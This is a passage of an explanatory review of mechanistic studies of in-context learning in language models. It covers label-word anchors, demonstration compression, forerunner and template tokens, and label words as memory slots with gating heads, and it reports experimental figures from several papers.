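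### Compressing the demonstrations

If label words hold most of what the model needs from the demonstrations, the model should be able to do without the rest. A label word's hidden state cannot depend on the query, so Wang and colleagues could compute these states once, store them for every layer, and place them before each new query instead of the full demonstrations.

Label-word states alone were not enough. The model tended to predict common words such as "the", apparently because it could no longer tell what sort of answer to give. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the hidden states of the template as well, which fits the finding by Min and colleagues that format matters. The average accuracies over the four datasets were:

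| What comes before the query | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 51.90% | 56.82% |
| Hidden states of the template and label words | 45.04% | 55.59% |
| Hidden states of the template and random other words, best of 20 sets | 41.72% | 52.34% |
| Hidden states of the template and random other words | 39.96% | 31.51% |
| Only the text of the template and label words | 38.77% | 40.83% |

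By these figures, compression lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for GPT-J (the paper's text gives 1.5) and 6.9 points for GPT2-XL. It made the models 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, with the largest gains on AGNews, where the demonstrations are longest.

The plain-text and hidden-state versions use the same template and label words, but only the stored hidden states could contain information from the reviews. GPT-J scored nearly 15 points higher with the hidden states, so they evidently carry useful information from the demonstrations.

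It is less clear how much of the information is in the label words, because the template includes the forerunner tokens, which can also carry information about the reviews. With template states and the best set of random words, GPT-J came within about three points of the anchor method. The random sets also leave out the label words, so the model has less information about which answers are allowed. Some of the anchor method's advantage may come from showing the model those answers, rather than from information the label words gathered from the reviews.

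The loss also looks bigger beside what the demonstrations add in the first place. Li and colleagues ran the released code with more datasets and, in most cases, five demonstrations per class:

| Model | Zero-shot | Compressed | Full demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (seven datasets) | 55.08% | 51.35% | 57.19% |
| GPT-J (nine datasets) | 61.40% | 65.87% | 68.14% |
| Llama2-7b (nine datasets) | 58.13% | 68.29% | 76.37% |

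Compression kept about two thirds of the gain over zero-shot for GPT-J and a little over half for Llama2-7b. For GPT2-XL, the main model in the original paper, compression did worse than using no demonstrations. Results also varied a lot between tasks. Llama2-7b lost nothing on TREC but 15 points on DBPedia, which has 14 classes. These models had not been trained to compress information into label words. *Anchor-based Large Language Models* (2024) took up the idea and trained models to compress text into designated anchor tokens.

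### Predicting which classes the model confuses

The last application concerns errors. If two label words have similar key vectors, the final position will tend to give them similar attention, and the model may confuse their classes. Differences between keys matter only in directions where the query vectors vary, so Wang and colleagues measured the distances between keys along the ten directions of greatest query variation, giving more weight to directions with more variation.

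"Label Words are Anchors" compared these distances with GPT2-XL's actual confusions on the 500 test questions in TREC. The two classes with the closest keys, "Description" and "Entity", were also the two that the model confused most. The distances also predicted confusion reasonably well for two other highly confused pairs, "Description" with "Abbreviation" and "Entity" with "Abbreviation".

Wang and colleagues call this a high correlation, but their evidence is two side-by-side heatmaps, with no coefficient. The six classes make only 15 pairs, and the test covers one model and one dataset. Description questions and entity questions may also be hard to tell apart for reasons unrelated to the label words. The keys might then be similar because the classes are similar, without causing the errors.

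### Small models and short prompts

The main experiments used correctly labelled demonstrations and models of up to 6 billion parameters. Min and colleagues found that random labels often reduce accuracy only slightly in models of that size. If that holds here, the link between a review and its label can't contribute much to many of the answers, which makes it puzzling that blocking the label words has such a large effect. Perhaps the label words mainly carry the information that a label belongs in this position. Repeating the blocking test with random labels would help to check this.

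The best evidence that label words carry more than this comes from an additional run on SST-2 with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B". GPT2-XL and GPT-J did no better than chance with these labels, so Wang and colleagues used LLaMA-33B with eight demonstrations per class. It scored 83.0%, so it must have learned from the demonstrations which letter to use. Blocking the label words again had more effect in the first five layers than in the last five, and attention to them in deep layers again tracked the answer. This makes it less likely that the final position simply matches the query to a familiar word, though the evidence comes from only one model and one dataset.

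Having one demonstration per class is a smaller concern. With two per class, GPT2-XL and GPT-J gave similar results on all four datasets.

Wang and colleagues list as limitations the size of their models and their focus on classification and on prompts without worked-out reasoning. Extending the hypothesis to other tasks would require refining it as well as running new experiments. In a translation prompt, for example, each demonstration ends with a whole sentence, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which token in that sentence would be the anchor.

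## Later tests of the label-word account

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, blocked attention from the final position to the label words in Llama 3 8B, a test that the original anchor paper did not include. Their wider study also covered Llama 3 70B and two Falcon models with 7 and 40 billion parameters. It used six sentence classification datasets, usually with four demonstrations.

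They divide in-context learning into three steps, which in the sample prompt would go as follows:

1. **Encode.** The model builds a representation of "A warm and funny film" in the hidden state of the colon after "Sentiment", the forerunner token. It does the same for the query at the final colon.
2. **Merge.** Attention heads copy this representation into the next token, "positive", whose hidden state then represents both the review and its label.
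3. **Retrieve and copy.** The final colon attends to label words that hold a review similar to the query, and copies their labels.

The last two steps form an induction circuit, which researchers already knew from simpler models. This circuit continues "A B … A" with "B". One head stores information at each token about the token before it, and a later head attends to the token whose predecessor matches the current one. Here the circuit matches texts with similar content.

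### The token before the label

The main correction to the anchor account concerns its first step. Cho and colleagues measured how well different tokens represent the input text by comparing their hidden states with the output of a separate model built to represent sentences. A token scores high if its hidden states place the same texts close together as the separate model's output does. In Llama 3 70B, label words scored poorly, while the forerunner token scored best, and its score rose over roughly the first 28 of 80 layers.

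The forerunner token also holds most of the information the model needs to answer. A simple classifier that used its hidden states at layer 34 of Llama 3 70B was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the model's own answers. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from extra labelled examples. Still, the result suggests that the model has largely determined the query's class before the halfway point of its layers, and that the later layers mostly turn this into a label word.

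The label words are still needed, because the model has to combine the review with its label somewhere after the forerunner token.

### Cutting the links

Cho and colleagues tested the steps by blocking attention between particular tokens in every layer of Llama 3 8B. With four demonstrations and no attention blocked, the model's accuracy was 68.55%.

| Change | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
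| Block demonstration texts from their forerunner tokens | −30.6 |
| Block the query text from the final position | −28.4 |
| Block forerunner tokens from their label words | −3.4 |
| Block label words from the final position | −10.2 |
| Remove all the demonstrations | −17.9 |

Blocking the same number of randomly chosen links lowered the score by at most 1.6 points, so these links matter. The fourth row supports the claim that the final position takes information from label words.

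But blocking that link removed 10.2 of the 17.9 points gained from the demonstrations, so over two fifths of the benefit survived. Some information must therefore take other routes. For example, the words of the query can attend to the earlier label words, and the final colon can then attend to the words of the query. The final colon can also attend to earlier forerunner tokens, where the model has already tried to predict a label. In a separate test, blocking the links between forerunner tokens lowered performance by another 1.6 points.

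The loss in the third row is small for a similar reason. A label word can attend directly to the words of the review, so it doesn't need the forerunner token's summary, even if that summary is the best one available.

In the first row, blocking the demonstration texts from their forerunner tokens left accuracy at about 38%, below the 50.7% that the model scored with no demonstrations. Part of that loss must come from the disruption itself, so these losses can't be read as shares of a total.

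### An explanation for robustness to wrong labels

Cho and colleagues also offer an explanation, based partly on measurements, for why wrong labels often do little harm. The heads that copy from the forerunner token to the label word behaved almost identically whether the label was right or wrong, so they don't filter out bad demonstrations. The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise the class of a text from forerunner tokens and applied it to label words. It could still detect the class of the text there, but less well when the label was wrong.

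They infer the rest of the explanation. They suggest that the label's meaning and the text's content partly share directions in the hidden state, so a matching label strengthens the trace of the text and a conflicting label weakens it. If "negative" follows a positive review, the label's hidden state would look less like that of a positive review. A later positive review would then match it less strongly, so the model would be less likely to copy the wrong label.

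This is plausible, but the study did not vary the overlap to see whether robustness changed with it. The explanation for larger models is even more speculative. Cho and colleagues propose, without testing it, that larger hidden states leave more room to keep labels and texts apart, which would make large models more sensitive to wrong labels.

### Template words and line breaks

Forerunner tokens are part of the template, and Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the whole template in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*. They sorted the tokens in the demonstrations into template tokens (such as "Article:" and "Answer:"), stopwords (such as "the" and "of", along with punctuation) and content words. After the model had processed the full prompt, they hid some of these groups from the query. They used six datasets and four demonstrations.

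The average accuracies for the 33-billion-parameter Llama model were:

| What the query could attend to | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 54.6% |
| Label words and content words | 47.9% |
| Label words and stopwords | 72.3% |
| Label words and template | 79.2% |
| Label words, template and stopwords | 80.1% |
| Full demonstrations | 81.6% |

Hiding the content words, which make up most of the prompt, lowered the score by only 1.5 points. Hiding the template while leaving content words and stopwords visible lowered it by 32.7 points. Other models showed the same pattern, including Mistral 7B and Llama 2.

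The content words still matter, because the template and stopword states contain information from them. When Bai and colleagues hid the content words only from the query, accuracy was 80.1%. It fell to 70.4% when they deleted those words from the prompt, so that no other token could take information from them. In three smaller Llama-type models, the accuracy gap between hiding and deleting ranged from 5.5 to 17.9 points.

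Much of the template's effect comes from line breaks. The researchers had hidden line breaks whenever they hid the template or the stopwords. When they left the line breaks visible, hiding the rest of the template lowered the 33B model's score by 9.2 points instead of 32.7, and Mistral 7B's by 3.8 points instead of 22.8. In these prompts, a line break follows each input and each label. A line break after a label can attend to both the text and its label, so it could store the pairing just as a label word can.

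Label words stayed visible in all these comparisons, so the table doesn't measure how much they matter. A smaller test, on a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another, also hid the label words. Accuracy fell from 79.0% with both the template and label words visible to 71.8% with only the template visible for the 33B model, and from 66.3% to 40.7% for the 7B model. Bai and colleagues conclude that template tokens can also serve as anchors. That fits the compression experiment by Wang and colleagues, where label-word states were of little use without the template states.

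The wording of the template also affects accuracy. Replacing its words with random letters, the same ones in every demonstration, lowered the 13B model's average accuracy from 70.4% to 49.3%. When the random letters differed between demonstrations, accuracy fell to 24.3%. The model seems to rely both on the meaning of words such as "Answer" and on the repetition of the same markers across demonstrations.

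### Label words as memory slots

Earlier researchers had extracted "task vectors" from the last token of a prompt. Inserting such a vector into a zero-shot prompt could work about as well as giving the model all the demonstrations. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng et al., 2024) identified label words as local carriers of this kind of information. Gao and Gao go further and ask what each label word stores and how the model uses it.

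They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, mostly with two classes and arbitrary labels. For example, a prompt might contain complaints labelled "bar" and compliments labelled "foo", followed by the unlabelled query "I would not go back to that place". On their account, each label word works like a memory slot whose key is the class of the preceding sentence and whose value is the label itself. The query is a complaint, so the model matches it to slots with the key "complaint" and retrieves the value "bar".

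The names come from how attention works. Tokens have key vectors, which help determine where a head attends, and value vectors, which hold the information that the head copies.

Gao and Gao measured each effect on the margin, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct label's probability to the other label's. The margin is expressed in nats. At one nat, the correct label is e (about 2.7) times as probable as the other. At two nats it is about 7.4 times as probable, and at zero the two labels are equally probable.

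To test keys and values separately, they used activation patching: they ran the model on pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and transferred selected vectors from one run to the other. In one experiment, they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt. Transferring only the values that the eight most selective heads took from the label words lowered Qwen's margin by 2.16 nats, while transferring the keys raised it by 0.56. In the other, they kept the labels but replaced one sentence with a sentence from the other class. Transferring the keys then lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, while transferring the values raised it by only 0.10.

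Changing the label affects the answer mainly through the values, and changing the class of the sentence affects it through the keys. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class barely changed the answer, which suggests that the slot's key reflects the class and little else about the sentence.

Qwen relies mainly on two groups of attention heads. About twenty writer heads, in layers 10 to 23 of 36, carry the class of each sentence to its label word. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers attend from the end of the prompt to the slots that match the query. This order agrees with the anchor hypothesis, but the class information reaches the label words later than Wang and colleagues proposed. The writer heads also attend to the sentence's own words, which may help explain why blocking forerunner tokens from label words hurt Llama 3 8B's performance so little.

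No single reader head is essential. Disabling twenty of them together lowered Qwen's margin by 0.74 nats, while disabling twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. In a separate test, copying the output of twenty readers from a prompt with the classes reversed reproduced about 60% of the change that the reversal causes in Qwen's answer, around half in Llama's and all of it in SmolLM3's.

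The memory can store only what the model already represents. When the classes depended on something like the third letter of a word, the model never learned the rule, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. Writing a suitable key into the slots by hand, along with a matching signal at the query, raised accuracy on such prompts from 50% to 71%. The model could therefore read from the memory on these tasks, but it did not produce suitable keys on its own.

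### The gate and the most recent label

Most text contains no demonstrations, so always copying labels would be a bad strategy. Gao and Gao found a signal, which they call a gate, that depends on whether any label has appeared more than once. With one demonstration per class, the model gave the right label as its next word only about 20% of the time. With two, it did so 60–80% of the time, and with six, 96% of the time.

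The gate works by changing how much attention goes to the first token of the prompt. A head's attention weights have to add up to one, so when there is nothing useful to read, the attention still has to go somewhere, and in these heads it goes to the first token. In one reader in Qwen, the first token received 91% of the attention when no label repeated and 21% when labels did.

A formula shows why this matters. Suppose a prompt has N label words, of which n follow sentences of the query's class. The share of a reader's attention that goes to those n words is

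share = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S),

where L and S are the attention scores of a matching label word and the first token, measured relative to a non-matching label word, and r covers the rest of the prompt. Take N = 4, n = 2, L = 2, S = 4 and, for simplicity, r = 0. The matching labels get about 21% of the attention. If the gate lowers S from 4 to 1, they get about 76%, although they match the query no better than before.

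When Gao and Gao added the gate signal to prompts without repeated labels, the first token's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 relative to matching labels in three strong readers. The formula also predicted attention fairly well when they went from twelve demonstrations to one per class. It failed at eighteen demonstrations, where it overestimated attention to the matching labels for over 90% of heads.

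They also trained small transformers from scratch to see when a gate develops. A gate appeared only when the training data made copying a label useless on prompts without repeats, and it appeared in all four runs that learned the task under those conditions.

The gate is a reason to be cautious when comparing this circuit with the original anchor experiments, because their main prompts had one demonstration per class and so no repeated labels. However, those prompts used meaningful labels, and the gate varies between models. On prompts without repeated labels, Llama-3.2-3B still produced a label 67% of the time, compared with 10% for Qwen.

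Another group of heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, works against the most recent label. Reader heads attend more to slots near the end of the prompt, so without the brakes the model would tend to repeat the last label. Disabling 24 brakes nearly tripled Qwen's average margin but also produced this bias, so a higher average margin isn't always an improvement.

### Following the demonstrations or the meaning of the words

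Unlike "foo" and "bar", labels such as "animal" and "food" have ordinary meanings that also point towards an answer. Gao and Gao separated the influence of these meanings from that of the labelled examples by giving the model the same prompts with normal and flipped labels.

Let R be the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, and P the part that follows the meaning of the words. With normal labels, both favour the same answer. With flipped labels, they favour opposite answers. If the margin always counts in favour of the answer that the demonstrations imply, then

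normal margin = R + P

flipped margin = R − P.

Qwen3-4B's average margins were 5.40 nats with normal labels and 0.35 with flipped ones. These correspond to odds of about 220 to 1 and 1.4 to 1 in favour of the demonstrated answer. R is half the sum of the margins, (5.40 + 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.9, and P is half their difference, (5.40 − 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.5. The demonstrations have a strong influence in both cases, but with flipped labels the meaning of the words almost cancels it.

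This can also explain why random labels often reduce accuracy so little. If about half the demonstrations support each answer, R should average roughly zero. P would remain, and at 2.5 nats the odds would still be about 12 to 1 for the right answer. Gao and Gao did not test random labels, so this is a prediction from their figures.

The same split applied across four sizes of Qwen3:

| Parameters | R | P | Normal margin | Flipped margin |
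|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | 2.18 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 3.30 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 5.40 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 6.74 | 1.05 |

Both R and P grow with model size, but R grows faster. Even the smallest model has readers, brakes and a working gate, so the growing tendency to follow flipped labels seems to come from a gradual change in the balance between existing mechanisms rather than from a new one. Instruction training raised both R and P in the 4B model to around 7 nats and left their ratio nearly unchanged.

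The arithmetic alone can't show that R and P come from separate mechanisms, since any two margins have a sum and a difference. If flipped labels also made the model attend less to the demonstrations, for instance, P would include some of that effect. Interventions provide better evidence. Gao and Gao kept the output of 189 selected heads at the end of Qwen's prompt and replaced the output of all the other heads there with output from another prompt of the same kind. R fell by only 0.16 nats. When they kept 189 random heads instead, R disappeared.

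That result needed a much larger circuit than the one they had found with arbitrary labels. The earlier set had lost 2.16 of the 2.86 nats, and they added 110 heads after searching for ones that mattered with meaningful labels. The model apparently has many more routes to the answer with meaningful labels than with "foo" and "bar". The study also covers only short sentences. Its main circuit handles a choice between two classes, so the study doesn't show how label words work in a task with many more, such as fourteen.
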